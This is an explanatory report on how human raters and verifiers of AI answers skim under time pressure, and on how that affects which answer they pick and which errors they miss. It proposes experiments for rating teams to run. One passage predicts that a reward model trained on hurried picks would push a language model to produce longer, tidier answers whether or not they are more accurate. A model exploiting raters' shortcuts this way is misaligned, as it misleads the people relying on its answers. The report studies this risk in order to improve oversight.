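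Raters often chose without finishing both answers. They rarely skipped words at the beginning of an answer and skipped more towards the end. On average, they skipped 21.7 of the 130 words in the answer they rejected (roughly 17%) and 15.6 of the 142 words in the one they chose (roughly 11%). A stricter measure counts only words that were under the mouse for at least 160 milliseconds, and by that measure raters covered 55% of the answers. They may still have read the rest, because people normally pass over short and predictable words very quickly.

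The difference in reading between the two answers is what we would expect if raters abandon an answer once they can tell it is poor. It is harder to explain with a single running total of evidence, because a rater would then stop partway through an answer whenever the total reached a boundary, which could happen as easily with a good answer as with a bad one. Raters went back to the answer they chose in 38% of trials and to the one they rejected in 25%, and 74% of those who re-read anything visited their chosen answer last, so some of the extra reading of the chosen answer may be a final check on a decision they had already made. Some answers may also have lost because raters had stopped reading them.

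Raters re-read the prompt or at least one of the answers in 54% of trials. Pairs of raters who agreed were more likely to have re-read something. Going back and forth between the two answers, which happened in 18% of trials, was more common among raters who disagreed. Raters who return once may often be checking something, while repeated switching looks more like indecision.

Raters who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for those who agreed. The difference adds up to about six seconds over two answers of average length. It could arise because pairs of answers that are close in quality take longer to judge and also produce more disagreement.

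Raters who agreed covered almost the same share of the words (58%) as raters who disagreed (57%). De Langis and colleagues take this to mean that skimming does not necessarily harm rating quality. But agreement is a poor test of quality, because three raters who all skip the last paragraph will all miss an error there and may agree perfectly. Agreement was not high either, as raters picked the same answer as the original data set 59% of the time.

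Uncovering text with a mouse could also make raters skip more or less than they normally would. It slows people down, as several participants in a pilot study complained. Slower reading lowers the rate of gain, as padding does, which could make raters give up earlier in the text. But the blur also stopped them from glancing over a whole page first, as Duggan and Payne's skimmers did, and that might have made them read more.

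The researchers also excluded the longest tenth of the items, which left a maximum length of 825 words, including the prompt. The answers came from a collection described in 2022, and some are very bad. In a comparison about flavourings for beef patties, one answer went off topic and discussed the use of mayonnaise as a weapon. The rater lingered over that phrase but still chose that answer. Raters may find it harder to dismiss an answer early when both are long and competently written.

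### Late content, answer order and length

A rater who leaves when the current rate of gain is low will miss anything important that comes after a dull stretch. Suppose some answers in the earlier example contain a serious error three minutes in, and finding it is worth as much as all the other information in the text. If more than about one answer in fourteen had such an error, it would be worth reading every answer to that point. But a rater who leaves each text after 1.7 minutes never sees these errors and so can't learn how common they are. A rule based on the recent rate of gain works badly for finding a single error, which is a different task from forming a general impression.

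PreferRead confirms that raters skip more words near the end of an answer, but the prediction that late errors change fewer picks is still untested. A rating team could test it by planting the same error near the beginning of an answer for some raters and near the end for others. If raters rejected the answer 86% of the time when the error was early and 78% when it was late, about 360 judgments for each position would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the prediction holds, a reward model trained on such picks would learn less about the ends of answers than about their beginnings. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts to encourage raters to finish. This is also untested, and raters might simply search the text for the answers.

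PreferRead placed the two answers in random order and found no tendency to pick the first or the second. Raters may still have read the second answer less closely, as readers did with later pages in the skimming experiments. The analysis of skipping does not test this, because it compares chosen answers with rejected ones, not first with second. With longer answers, a bias toward either one could appear, and randomising the order to guard against it takes no extra effort.

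There are only predictions about how answer length affects reading time. According to the table, raters should spend longer on a padded answer than on a concise one if the whole batch is padded, and less time if the two are mixed. Reading time would depend on how quickly the reader gains useful information, not on length itself. A team could test this by adding filler to half the answers in some batches and to all of them in others, then recording how long raters spend on each answer and how far they read. The same experiment could vary how long the next item takes to load, since the theorem predicts that raters will read further when moving on takes longer.

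## Estimating what skimming and fast reading cost in comprehension

Adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, according to *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), a review of 190 studies with 18,573 participants. At that speed, two AI answers of 500 words each take about 4.2 minutes to read. Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words per minute, so they would need 3.3 to 5.7 minutes, plus time to read the prompt and decide. A rater who chooses after 90 seconds has either covered the text at about 667 words per minute or left some of it unread.

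Many textbooks give an average reading speed of about 300 words per minute, which Brysbaert considers an overestimate. Older adults and people reading English as a second language are slower than average. The raters in PreferRead read about 180 to 190 words per minute, but having to uncover the text with a mouse slowed them down.

Reading for errors can take longer still. In the Chapman–Cook test, students read 30-word paragraphs and marked a word that spoiled the sense, such as a mention of a flower shop in a story about buying shoes. They read about 309 words per minute because the text was very easy. Two similar tests with harder text gave averages of 212 and 130 to 154 words per minute. At 130 to 212 words per minute, 1,000 words take 4.7 to 7.7 minutes. Miles Tinker, who used the easy test, objected that the harder ones mixed speed with accuracy, apparently because readers could easily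 miss the wrong words. Verifiers can easily miss errors too, so the slower figures are probably a better guide to their work.

### Why 667 words per minute means skipped text

A reader's eyes stop for about a quarter of a second, jump forward and stop again, taking in useful information only during the stops. Brysbaert quotes a rough calculation by Mark Seidenberg, who assumes four stops per second and seven clearly visible letters at each. That makes 1,680 letters per minute, or 280 words if each word takes up five letters and a space. At 667 words per minute, each stop would have to cover about 17 characters, of which the reader would see seven clearly, or 42% of the text.

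The true share may be higher, because people also pick up some information from the letters on either side of where they are looking. The University of Pittsburgh's lecture notes *Eye Movements in Reading* describe an experiment by McConkie and Rayner that hid all but a small window of text around that point. A seven-character window cut reading speed by 60%, while a 31-character window left it normal. In The American Scholar's *Reading Fast and Slow*, the psychologist Jessica Love puts the limit for reading every word at 500 words per minute, with no time for going back or for any understanding beyond recognising the words. Even at that limit, a rater could read only three-quarters of a 1,000-word pair in 90 seconds.

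People can read faster if they don't have to move their eyes. *Does reading speed matter?*, from the Center for Educational Progress, gives about 800 words per minute as the fastest confirmed speed with comprehension, in a laboratory task that showed words one after another in the same place. Readers of ordinary pages have to move their eyes, and understanding may have its own speed limit. *A Lingering Question Addressed*, which compares reading with listening, cites evidence that people understand speech well up to about 275 words per minute. Ronald Carver presented 100-word passages at 80 to 500 words per minute and found that people took in the most information per minute at about 300, whether they read or listened.

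Familiar text is an exception. In *Processing changes across reading encounters*, people read a passage faster each time they saw it but became no worse at spotting misspellings that were not real words. A rater who has seen an item before may therefore read it quickly without skipping anything. The same could be true, to a lesser extent, of a second answer that closely resembles the first, but the experiments used only repeated passages.

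### What trained speed readers understand

*So Much to Read, So Little Time* (Rayner, Schotter and colleagues, 2016) reviews the research on speed reading and, according to Brysbaert, explains why nobody can read more than 1,000 words per minute without a severe loss of understanding. According to the Association for Psychological Science's press release on the review, *Speed Reading Promises Are Too Good to Be True, Scientists Find*, skimming can still be enough to get the gist. Very fast readers usually know the topic already, and without that knowledge they often can't answer substantive questions about the text. An expert rater may therefore follow a familiar argument after reading only parts of it, but the same knowledge could lead them to fill a gap with what the answer should have said.

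In 1982, Just, Carpenter and Masson compared trained speed readers, who read at 600 to 700 words per minute, with untrained people who read normally at 250 and others who were told to skim at the speed readers' pace. Eye tracking showed that the speed readers looked at a few words here and there. They did relatively well on general questions, which they could answer from those words and what they already knew, but very poorly on details they had skipped. The untrained skimmers had almost the same eye movements and test results. Saida (2004) likewise found longer eye jumps and shorter stops both in fast readers and in normal readers who had to keep up with them.

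A speed-reading course is therefore unlikely to help raters notice details at 667 words per minute. The effect of a smaller increase is less clear. Guy Buswell, who studied eye movements, claimed in 1959 that college students could read 100 to 300 words per minute faster without scoring lower on comprehension tests. Love is sceptical of such training research because some studies had no control group and others included no questions about the text.

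### Gist, important points and details

Masson's four experiments on skimming, also from 1982, used texts of 400 to 1,000 words, about the length of one or two AI answers. Participants read them at different speeds and then judged whether statements were in the text or consistent with it. Some statements covered points that other readers had rated as important, some covered unimportant details, and some required an inference.

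After normal reading in the first experiment, d′ for stories was about 2.2 for important statements and 1.8 for unimportant ones, or about 86% and 82% correct for someone who favours neither answer. Faster reading lowered d′ by roughly the same amount for all kinds of statement. Duggan and Payne (2006), in *How much do we understand when skim reading?*, found the same pattern. Dyson and Haselgrove (2000) had people read 500-word texts on a screen at about twice their normal speed. Scores fell about equally for general and specific questions, but people did better on the general ones at both speeds.

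In these experiments, skimmers lost some of the gist as well as some of the details. They still knew more of the gist than of the details because gist is easier to remember at any reading speed. It is therefore slightly misleading to say that skimming preserves the gist.

The 2009 study by Duggan and Payne used longer articles, which gave readers more text to choose from. Students either skimmed a whole article at 600 words per minute or read half of it normally in the same time, and were tested on the whole article. The table gives the results of the first experiment, with true and false statements weighted equally.

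| Statements about | Skimmed the whole article | Read half the article |
|---|---|---|
| Important points | 77.5% correct (d′ 1.67) | 69% correct (d′ 1.13) |
| Unimportant details | 65% correct (d′ 0.92) | 64.5% correct (d′ 0.86) |
| Inferences from the text | 73% correct (d′ 1.38) | 70.5% correct (d′ 1.21) |

Only the difference for important points was statistically clear. For details, skimming everything was about as good as reading half and knowing nothing about the rest.

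This experiment had no group that read the whole article normally, so we can only roughly estimate how such a group would have scored. Suppose students who read half the article took in exactly half of the relevant statements and guessed on the others with 50% accuracy. Their overall scores then imply 88% accuracy on important points they had read and 79% on details they had read. Compared with a full reading, skimming would lower accuracy by about 10 percentage points on important points and 14 on details. Skimmers would thus lose 28% of the improvement over guessing that a full reading gives on important points, and 48% on details. The true loss would be larger if the students who read half the article ran out of time before finishing it, which is likely, and smaller if they could make educated guesses about the other half.

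In the second experiment, the comparison group saw either the first or the second half of every paragraph. Skimmers no longer had a clear advantage, even on important points (d′ was 1.42 for skimmers, compared with 1.27 and 1.21 for people who saw half-paragraphs). Duggan and Payne conclude that skimming may help mainly because people sample the whole text, and less because they find the most important parts.

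The benefit of skimming also depended on how easily people could move around the text. When the article was laid out as a website with few links between pages, skimmers did no better on important points than people who read half the article (1.19 and 1.22). With more links, skimmers again did better (1.44 and 1.05). A rating page that shows only a few lines of each answer at a time could make skimming less effective for the same reason.

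Skimmers were also sometimes too ready to accept statements. In the first experiment, they wrongly accepted 40% of false statements about details, compared with 32% for students who had read half the article. Skimmers leaned towards "true" in two of the four experiments, and in the 2006 study they were too willing to accept complicated statements as consistent with the text. If verifiers have the same tendency, those who skim will let more faulty answers through. But the evidence is mixed. In Sultan and colleagues' experiment on headlines, the six-second limit did not clearly shift people towards either verdict.

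### What a skimming rater is likely to miss

Participants in these experiments were preparing for memory tests, whereas raters compare two answers and can look back at them. The table therefore shows what the findings suggest about rating, not measured effects on raters.

| What the rater has to notice | Likely loss from skimming | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Topic and main claim | Small | Writers usually repeat them or put them early. |
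| Tone and structure | Small | Almost any passage shows the tone, and a glance shows the layout. |
| A wrong number | Large | It may appear only once, in a sentence the rater skips. |
| A missing condition | Large | The rater has to read everything to know that it isn't there. |
| A contradiction between distant passages | Very large | The rater has to read both passages and remember the first. |

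Suppose two answers are equally good except that one contains a wrong number. A rater who reads a random 42% of the text has at most a 42% chance of noticing it. If they guess when they miss it, they will pick the better answer at most 71% of the time. If the flaw is a contradiction between two passages, the chance of reading both is 18%, and accuracy falls to at most 59%. When the flawed answer is also the more polished one, a rater who misses the flaw may choose that answer instead of guessing, which would lower accuracy to at most 42% for the wrong number and 18% for the contradiction.

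Skimmers don't read at random, so whether they catch an error also depends on its position and appearance. They are more likely to miss late errors because readers skip more towards the end. Formatting may also draw their attention away from an error. *The Impact of Skim Reading and Navigation When Reading Hyperlinks* (2020) found that when people could click on links in a web page, they fully processed only the linked words, even when reading for comprehension. The researchers suggest that readers treat links as signs of important information. If raters treat bold text and headings the same way, they could miss an error in the plain text below a correct heading.

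Looking back through a text is probably more useful for finding contradictions than reading it steadily. The British Psychological Society describes a study of 44 students by Hyönä and Nurminen, in which those who often looked back at headings and key sentences understood the text better than those who read straight through. This is only a correlation, and better readers may simply know when to look back. The skimmers in Duggan and Payne's first experiment returned to a page only once on average, so they had little opportunity to compare distant passages.

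Time pressure can also reduce the benefit of outside sources. Allen and colleagues cite a study of clinical decisions in which a medical search system improved accuracy by 32% under the least time pressure but only 6% under the most. A verifier with time to look up a claim may not have time to read and use what they find.

Raters won't catch every error just by taking more time. Love describes studies that asked people how many animals Moses took on the ark. Many didn't notice that it should have been Noah, even though the question was only one sentence long. A rater who reads every word of an answer can still miss a false detail that fits what they expect.

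### Measuring the loss in a rating job

A team can estimate how much comprehension its raters lose by reading fast if it tests them under two time limits. For a pair of answers totaling 1,000 words, the shorter limit could be the raters' usual time, such as 90 seconds, and the longer could be six minutes, which is enough for someone who reads 175 words per minute. The difference in scores will show how much raters miss at their present pace, though two limits won't show the whole accuracy curve.

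For each pair, the team writes true and false statements about main points and details from the beginning and end of the answers. A false statement might change one number or leave out a condition. Some statements should require the rater to connect distant passages. People who have not read the answers should also judge the statements, because many are easy to guess from general knowledge.

A computer randomly assigns each rater and pair to one of the limits. Raters first choose the better answer, then the text disappears and they answer the questions. Raters who expect questions about details late in the text will start reading for them, so each rater should take the test only once or twice, without advance notice.

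The share of comprehension that raters keep under the shorter limit is

(score with the short limit − score without reading) / (score with the long limit − score without reading).

Suppose people correctly answer 55% of questions about details late in a text without reading it, 70% after reading for 90 seconds and 85% after reading for six minutes. Raters who read for 90 seconds then get half the gain of a full reading, 15 percentage points out of 30. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 70% and 85%, the team needs about 120 responses to such questions under each time limit, and more if each rater answers several. It should calculate the share of the gain separately for main points and details, and for early and late content, because an average could hide a large loss on late details.

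Raters who understand less of what they read don't always choose a different answer, so some of the pairs should contain a planted error near the end that makes one answer clearly worse. If raters with 90 seconds choose the better answer in these pairs as often as raters with six minutes, the team has little reason to give raters more time for similar work.

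## Recognising when time pressure changes how raters judge

Having too little time may change what raters base their picks on, as well as causing more mistakes. In the diffusion model, hurried raters lower their boundary and act on less of the same evidence. Their extra errors are random, so a vote among several raters removes many of them. But raters might instead switch to a simpler method, such as comparing the answers on a single quality. They would then tend to make the same errors, which a vote can't correct.

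### Full and simplified rules

Psychologists distinguish a thorough method of choosing between options with several attributes from various shortcuts. In *weighted adding*, a person scores each option on every attribute, multiplies each score by the attribute's importance and picks the option with the highest total. In *lexicographic choice*, they pick the option that is best on the most important attribute and look at the next attribute only to break a tie. *Take-the-best* applies the same procedure to questions with a right answer, starting with the attribute that best predicts that answer.

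Suppose a rater gives factual accuracy a weight of 0.40, completeness 0.35 and clarity 0.25. Answer A is more accurate, while answer B is more complete and clearer. With weighted adding, A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.60, so the rater picks B. With take-the-best, the rater compares accuracy first and picks A without comparing completeness or clarity.

The two rules usually agree. If the rater notes only which answer is better on each attribute, or that they tie, 26 patterns are possible besides a complete tie. The rules disagree on two of them, the one above and its mirror image. A random batch of items may therefore contain few pairs that show which rule a rater is using.

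Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, used computer simulation to compare the effort and accuracy of ten such rules. (This is not the Payne who studied skimming with Duggan.) They measured effort by counting elementary steps, such as reading a value or comparing two values, and scored accuracy from 0 for random choice to 1 for weighted adding. When some attributes mattered much more than others, lexicographic choice scored about 0.90 with around 40% of the steps that weighted adding took.

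In one setting, the score for weighted adding fell to about 0.2 under a limit of 50 steps. The score for elimination by aspects, which checks one attribute at a time and discards options that fall below a cutoff, fell only from 0.69 to 0.56. Weighted adding scored poorly because it often ran out of steps before it had evaluated every option. This is less of a problem with two answers than with the eight options in some of the simulations, but a rater who studies answer A closely can still run out of time before reaching B.

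### Speeding up, filtering and switching

Payne and colleagues then tested whether people adapt in this way. Students chose among four gambles, each with four possible outcomes, and used a mouse to open on-screen boxes showing the payoffs and probabilities. In one experiment, 16 students had either no time limit or 15 seconds per choice. In the other, 10 students had no limit or 25 seconds.

| Measure | No limit → 15 seconds | No limit → 25 seconds |
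|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened | 35.0 → 16.7 | 37.3 → 23.2 |
| Time per box | 0.67 s → 0.49 s | 0.65 s → 0.56 s |
| Share of time on the likeliest outcome | 37% → 40% | 31% → 33% |
| Search order (+1 = one gamble at a time, −1 = one attribute at a time) | −0.22 → −0.28 | No clear change |

Payne and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure first speed up, then filter out less important information, and switch to a simpler rule only when the pressure is severe. *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1993) developed the wider idea that people choose a strategy by balancing effort against accuracy.

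The evidence for speeding up is strong, since it was clear in both experiments. The proposed sequence is less certain. The change in search order under the 15-second limit narrowly missed statistical significance, although students divided their time less evenly among the attributes, as a simpler rule would require. Ten students are also too few to rule out a small switch at 25 seconds.

The 15-second limit reduced students' accuracy mainly in the first half of the session. By the second half, they did about as well with the limit as without it. Raters might adapt too, so a team that tests a new time limit for only an hour could overestimate how much it reduces accuracy.

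Raters who speed up spend less time on each word, and raters who filter skip more words, so a log of what raters read can reveal both adjustments. To detect a change in the rule raters use to choose an answer, the team also has to look at which answers raters pick.

### One process with different stopping points

Lowering the decision boundary can produce the same choices as switching to a simpler rule. Lee and Cummins (2004), in *Evidence accumulation in decision making*, treat take-the-best and full adding as versions of one sequential-sampling process, in which a person examines attributes in order and keeps a running total. A person who stops at the first evidence for either option is using take-the-best, while one who stops only after examining every attribute is adding all the evidence.

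In the example, A leads by 0.40 after the rater compares accuracy. Completeness cuts that lead to 0.05, and clarity puts B ahead by 0.20. A rater who stops at a lead of 0.3 picks A after one attribute. A rater who requires a lead of 0.5 never reaches it, so they compare all three attributes and pick B. With these weights, any required lead up to 0.40 gives the same picks as take-the-best, and any higher one gives the same picks as weighted adding.

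The order in which a rater checks the criteria also matters. If the rater who stops at a lead of 0.3 checks clarity first and completeness second, B leads by 0.25 after the first check and by 0.60 after the second, so this rater picks B without checking accuracy.

In the simple diffusion model, the drift rate is constant, so a rater who lowers the boundary makes more errors but still picks the better answer more often than not. When a rater takes in attributes in a fixed order, the early evidence can favour the worse answer, and a lower boundary can then lead the rater to pick that answer most of the time.

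*Sequential evidence accumulation in decision making* (2008) offers a similar explanation, in which people gather information until they are as confident as they want to be. It also describes the evidence on take-the-best as mixed, with several studies finding only limited use of the rule.

Ties can help distinguish lowering the stopping point from ignoring some attributes. If two answers are equal on the first attributes, a rater with a low stopping point has no evidence favouring either answer yet and should continue to the next attribute, while a rater who ignores the later attributes will guess.

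### What people drop when they hurry

Rieskamp and Hoffrage (2008), in *Inferences under time pressure*, report three experiments in which people looked up information on a computerised board before making a judgment. Some had a time limit, while others had no deadline but faced an opportunity cost, meaning that they lost out by deciding slowly. A lexicographic rule predicted their judgments best under high pressure of either kind, whereas a weighted sum of all the information predicted them best under low pressure.

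Raters who are paid per item earn less per hour when they spend longer on each one, so they may simplify their judgments even if the team sets no time limit. But the better fit of the lexicographic rule, which chooses by the most important criterion on which the options differ, doesn't show that people changed their method. A model in which they keep the same method but decide on less evidence can predict the same choices.

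Telling people to be accurate may not help if the incentives stay the same. In the experiments in *When time is money*, delay reduced what people could earn, and those who aimed for accuracy had a lower expected payoff than those who aimed to save effort. Raters paid per item could also earn less if they follow an instruction to be careful, so they may stop following it.

In *Satisficing in split-second decision making is characterized by strategic cue discounting* (2016), Oh, Beck and colleagues concluded that people under severe time pressure drop the least informative cues and keep combining the rest. Oh describes the experiment in *Cognitive and Neural Mechanisms of Adaptive Satisficing Decision Making* (2017). Participants learned by trial and error which of two pictures was more likely to win. The pictures varied in colour, shape, contour and line orientation, and some cues were more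 informative than others. Everyone first had two seconds per choice. The limit then fell to 750 milliseconds for 43 people and to 500 milliseconds for another 36.

| Time limit | Cues in the best-fitting model | Picks of the better picture |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | All four | 74% and 71% in the two groups |
| 750 milliseconds | The best three | 72% |
| 500 milliseconds | The best two | 64% |

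Take-the-best was among the models tested, but it didn't fit best at any limit.

When the two best cues were the same in both pictures, people with two seconds picked the better picture 59.5% of the time, and people with 500 milliseconds did so 49.3% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The group with 500 milliseconds answered after 369 milliseconds on average, about as quickly as on other trials. This suggests that they ignored the remaining cues, though they may also have answered early to be sure of meeting the deadline.

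The result at 750 milliseconds is weaker, and Oh calls it equivocal. When only the least informative cue differed, accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 58.9% at two seconds. If people had stopped using that cue, their accuracy should have fallen to 50%.

When asked how they had decided, only five of the 43 people in the 750-millisecond group described strategies that matched the ones the models inferred for them. A rating team should therefore be wary of relying on raters' own accounts of how they judge under pressure.

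### Why hurried raters might rely on appearance

In the experiments with gambles and pictures, important attributes were about as easy to inspect as unimportant ones, so people could save time and still use the most important information. By contrast, someone rating an AI answer can see its length and formatting at a glance and notice a confident tone within a sentence or two, but may need several minutes to check the facts.

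Suppose a rater gives accuracy a weight of 0.60, completeness 0.30 and presentation 0.10. Checking accuracy takes three minutes, completeness one minute and presentation six seconds. Presentation therefore covers the most weight per minute of checking (1.0), followed by completeness (0.30) and accuracy (0.20), which is the reverse of their importance. If response A is more accurate but response B is more complete and better presented, a rater with five minutes can check all three criteria and will pick A. A rater with 90 seconds can't check accuracy, so one who makes the best use of the time checks completeness and presentation instead and picks B.

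Favouring longer or tidier answers can work well as a shortcut if those answers are better on average. But the shortcut may become less reliable once developers train on the raters' choices. A reward model that learns to favour length and formatting will push the language model to produce more of both, whether or not its answers become more accurate.

This is a prediction about raters, since the experiments above didn't involve AI-written text. A drop in raters' accuracy under a time limit, like the one seen in people judging headlines, wouldn't be enough to confirm it, because accuracy alone doesn't show which features raters relied on.

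### A separate regression for each time limit

A team can test the prediction by measuring how strongly correctness and length affect raters' picks under a short time limit and a long one. It needs pairs of answers in which one is known to be correct and the other contains an error, with the correct answer longer in half the pairs and shorter in the rest. The team assigns the time limits at random, then fits a separate logistic regression of picks on correctness and length for each limit.

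The team should compare the ratio of the coefficients, because their absolute size also depends on caution. In the simple diffusion model, the log odds of picking an answer are 2bv, where b is the boundary, which represents caution, and v is the drift rate. If v is a weighted sum of the differences between the answers, halving b halves every coefficient and leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio changes if raters give length more weight relative to the other differences.

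The table shows both possibilities with invented coefficients. The last column assumes that five raters err independently.

| Condition | Correctness coefficient | Length coefficient | Right when the correct answer is longer | Right when it is shorter | Majority of five right when it is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six minutes | 2.0 | 0.4 | 92% | 83% | 96% |
| 90 seconds, boundary halved | 1.0 | 0.2 | 77% | 69% | 82% |
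| 90 seconds, more reliance on length | 0.5 | 0.8 | 79% | 43% | 36% |

Hurried raters who only lowered their decision boundary would look almost the same as those who rely on length if the correct answer were always longer. The two groups differ on pairs where the correct answer is shorter. On those pairs, taking a majority vote improves accuracy among the raters who only lowered their boundary and reduces it among those who rely on length.

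A change in the ratio doesn't prove that raters have changed their rule. The process described by Lee and Cummins also predicts this change if raters look at length first. A head start towards the longer answer can produce it too, because the head start matters more when the boundary is low. Suppose the drift rate is 1 and a rater starts 0.25 towards the longer answer. Lowering the boundary from 1 to 0.5 reduces accuracy from 79% to 46% when the shorter answer is correct. In the regression, the correctness coefficient would fall from 2.0 to 1.0 and the length coefficient would rise from about 0.7 to 1.2, although the rater's method is the same. In both cases, the picks depend more on length because raters have taken in too little other information.

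Simple percentages are a poor substitute for the regression because they can make less consistent choices look like a greater taste for risk. In *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, Olschewski and Rieskamp (2021) found that people chose risky gambles more often under high time pressure. In the first of two experiments, 43 people had either 2 or 30 seconds per choice. In their models, the change came mainly from less consistent choices, and the number of people using simple strategies rose only slightly.

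Random errors pull any percentage towards 50%. If raters pick the longer answer 40% of the time without a time limit and 45% with one, they may simply be making more random errors. A rise from 60% to 70% would need another explanation.

Lindig-León, Kaur and Braun (2022) used separate regressions in this way in *From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task*. Sixteen people sorted panels of abstract symbols into two classes, with time limits of one, three or five seconds. They were right 52%, 62% and 64% of the time, respectively, when the best possible score was about 80%. Their choices depended almost entirely on one feature at the one-second limit, but they also used another when they had more time.

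Their results also show that individual estimates can be unstable. With a five-second limit, the main feature had an average coefficient of 7.4, but the standard deviation between people was 19. Logistic regression can produce such extreme values when a feature predicts nearly all of a person's choices in a small sample, and each person judged only about 100 panels at each time limit. A rating team should therefore use a hierarchical fit.

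The number of judgments needed depends on how much the ratio changes. About 50 judgments of each kind of pair under each time limit would give an 80% chance of detecting a change as large as the one between the first and last rows of the table. If the length coefficient stayed at 0.4 while the correctness coefficient fell from 2.0 to 1.0, the team would need roughly 750. Both figures hold only if the judgments are independent.

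If the ratio stays the same, the team can consider using more raters with less time each. If length gains influence, the team should give raters more time or make the shortcut less useful, for example by pairing answers of similar length. The same test works for formatting and tone if the team varies each independently of correctness.

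## How verifiers decide to stop looking for an error

A rater who compares two answers can stop once one looks sufficiently better. A verifier can stop as soon as they find an error, because a single invented reference is enough to reject an answer. But no single passage can prove that an answer is sound, so a verifier can accept it only by giving up the search, at the risk of missing an error they haven't yet found.

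The simple diffusion model fits this task badly because it assumes that evidence for either verdict arrives at a steady average rate. Verifiers gain a little evidence that an answer is correct from each passage without an error, but they can stop as soon as they find one. Suppose an answer takes five minutes to read and an error is equally likely to be anywhere in it. Verifiers who find the error on their first reading do so after two and a half minutes on average, but they need all five minutes to accept a sound answer. A slow "correct" verdict therefore doesn't indicate doubt, and the EZ-diffusion equations would give misleading estimates of ability and caution.

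### What a clean passage proves

Suppose 10 of 100 answers contain one error each, equally likely to be anywhere in the answer. A verifier notices 80% of the errors they reach and never flags correct text. By halfway through each answer, the verifier has reached five errors and noticed four. Six of the remaining 96 answers contain an error, so each has a 6.3% chance of being faulty. If 50 of the 100 answers had contained an error, the verifier would have noticed 20 by halfway, and 30 of the remaining 80 answers (37.5%) would be faulty.

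In general, the chance that an error remains is

q(1 − 0.8f) / (1 − 0.8qf),

where q is the share of answers with an error and f is the share of the text read so far. The last row of the table assumes that a second reading catches 80% of the errors that the first one missed.

| Read without finding an error | Chance of an error if 10% of answers have one | Chance of an error if 50% have one | Errors missed by stopping here |
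|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Half | 6.3% | 37.5% | 60% |
| Everything once | 2.2% | 16.7% | 20% |
| Everything twice | 0.4% | 3.8% | 4% |

The share of errors missed depends only on how much the verifier reads, so the error rate matters because it affects when they stop. A verifier who stops once the chance of an error falls to 5% will read about two-thirds of each answer in the first batch and miss 47% of the errors. In the second batch, they will read nearly everything twice and miss 5%.

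### When more checking stops being worthwhile

A rational verifier weighs the time that more checking takes against the errors it is likely to find. Suppose each missed error later takes up 100 minutes of someone's time, and a full reading takes five minutes. Another reading is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above about 6%.

| Answers with an error | Best number of readings | Errors missed | Faulty answers accepted per 100 |
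|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 100% | 2 |
| 10% | 1 | 20% | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 4% | 2 |

The last column is the same in all three rows partly by coincidence, but it stays below about six at any error rate. Missing a large share of rare errors can therefore be sensible if the verifier knows how rare they are. A verifier who believes that 2% of answers are faulty when the true figure is 10% will read nothing and accept ten faulty answers per 100.

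In this example, a verifier with good reason to start reading should finish, because the unread part is at least as likely to contain an error as the part they have read. Stopping halfway makes sense if errors are more common near the beginning, or if the verifier checks the most suspicious claims first.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a model from search theory in which checking gradually becomes less productive. The chance of finding an existing error within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find one. The best checking time is κ·ln(q/q₀), where q is the share of answers that are faulty and q₀ is the share below which checking isn't worthwhile. If κ is five minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, q₀ is about 0.85%. The verifier should check for 12 minutes when 10% of answers are faulty and for 50 seconds when 1% are. In both cases, 0.85% of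 all answers are faulty ones that the verifier accepts, so a more accurate AI system saves checking time without reducing the number of errors that get through.

Under the same model, if a full five-minute reading catches 80% of errors, covering the whole text in half the time catches 55%, while reading half of it at the normal speed catches 40%. This favours a quick look at everything, except for errors that a reader notices only by connecting distant passages.

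### Rare targets in images

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for targets in pictures somewhat like baggage scans. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that each time people correctly report no target, they give up a little sooner on the next picture.

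Fleck and Mitroff questioned that explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Twenty young adults looked for a tool among 3 to 18 objects. Half could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed, no corrections | Tools missed, corrections allowed | Missed per 1,000 pictures, no corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% | 50 |
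| 10% | 19% | 10% | 19 |
| 2% | 31% | 10% | 6 |

When people could correct their responses, the tool's rarity no longer had a statistically clear effect on how often they missed it. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but had pressed the "absent" key too quickly. In later experiments with X-ray images of luggage, allowing corrections did not eliminate the effect of rarity. Verifiers who read for minutes are less likely to make such slips, but letting them reopen the last item has little downside.

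The last column shows that total misses fell as tools became rarer, even though people missed a larger share of them. A team should therefore track both the number of misses and the miss rate.

People are also more likely to miss a kind of target that rarely appears. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from an airport-scanner game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Verifiers who often find wrong dates might likewise overlook a rarer kind of error, such as a reversed conclusion.

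### Quitting early and dismissing what one sees

A verifier can miss an error by stopping before reaching it, or by reading it and deciding that it is fine. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) distinguish a quitting threshold, which determines how long people search before answering "absent", from a decision criterion, which determines how much an item must look like a target before they call it one. As targets became rarer, people answered "absent" sooner and required stronger evidence to answer "present". Their ability to tell targets from other items did not change, nor did the time they took to find a target.

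To learn why verifiers miss errors, a rating team can plant errors in a text and record how far each verifier reads. Verifiers who stop before reaching an error need a reason to keep reading. Those who read the error and accept it may need clearer guidelines on what counts as an error.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were less willing to answer "present", by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to detect targets did not reliably change. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. The shift was larger when people learned after each picture whether they had been right. Verifiers seldom get such feedback, so they may be less affected than people in many of the experiments.

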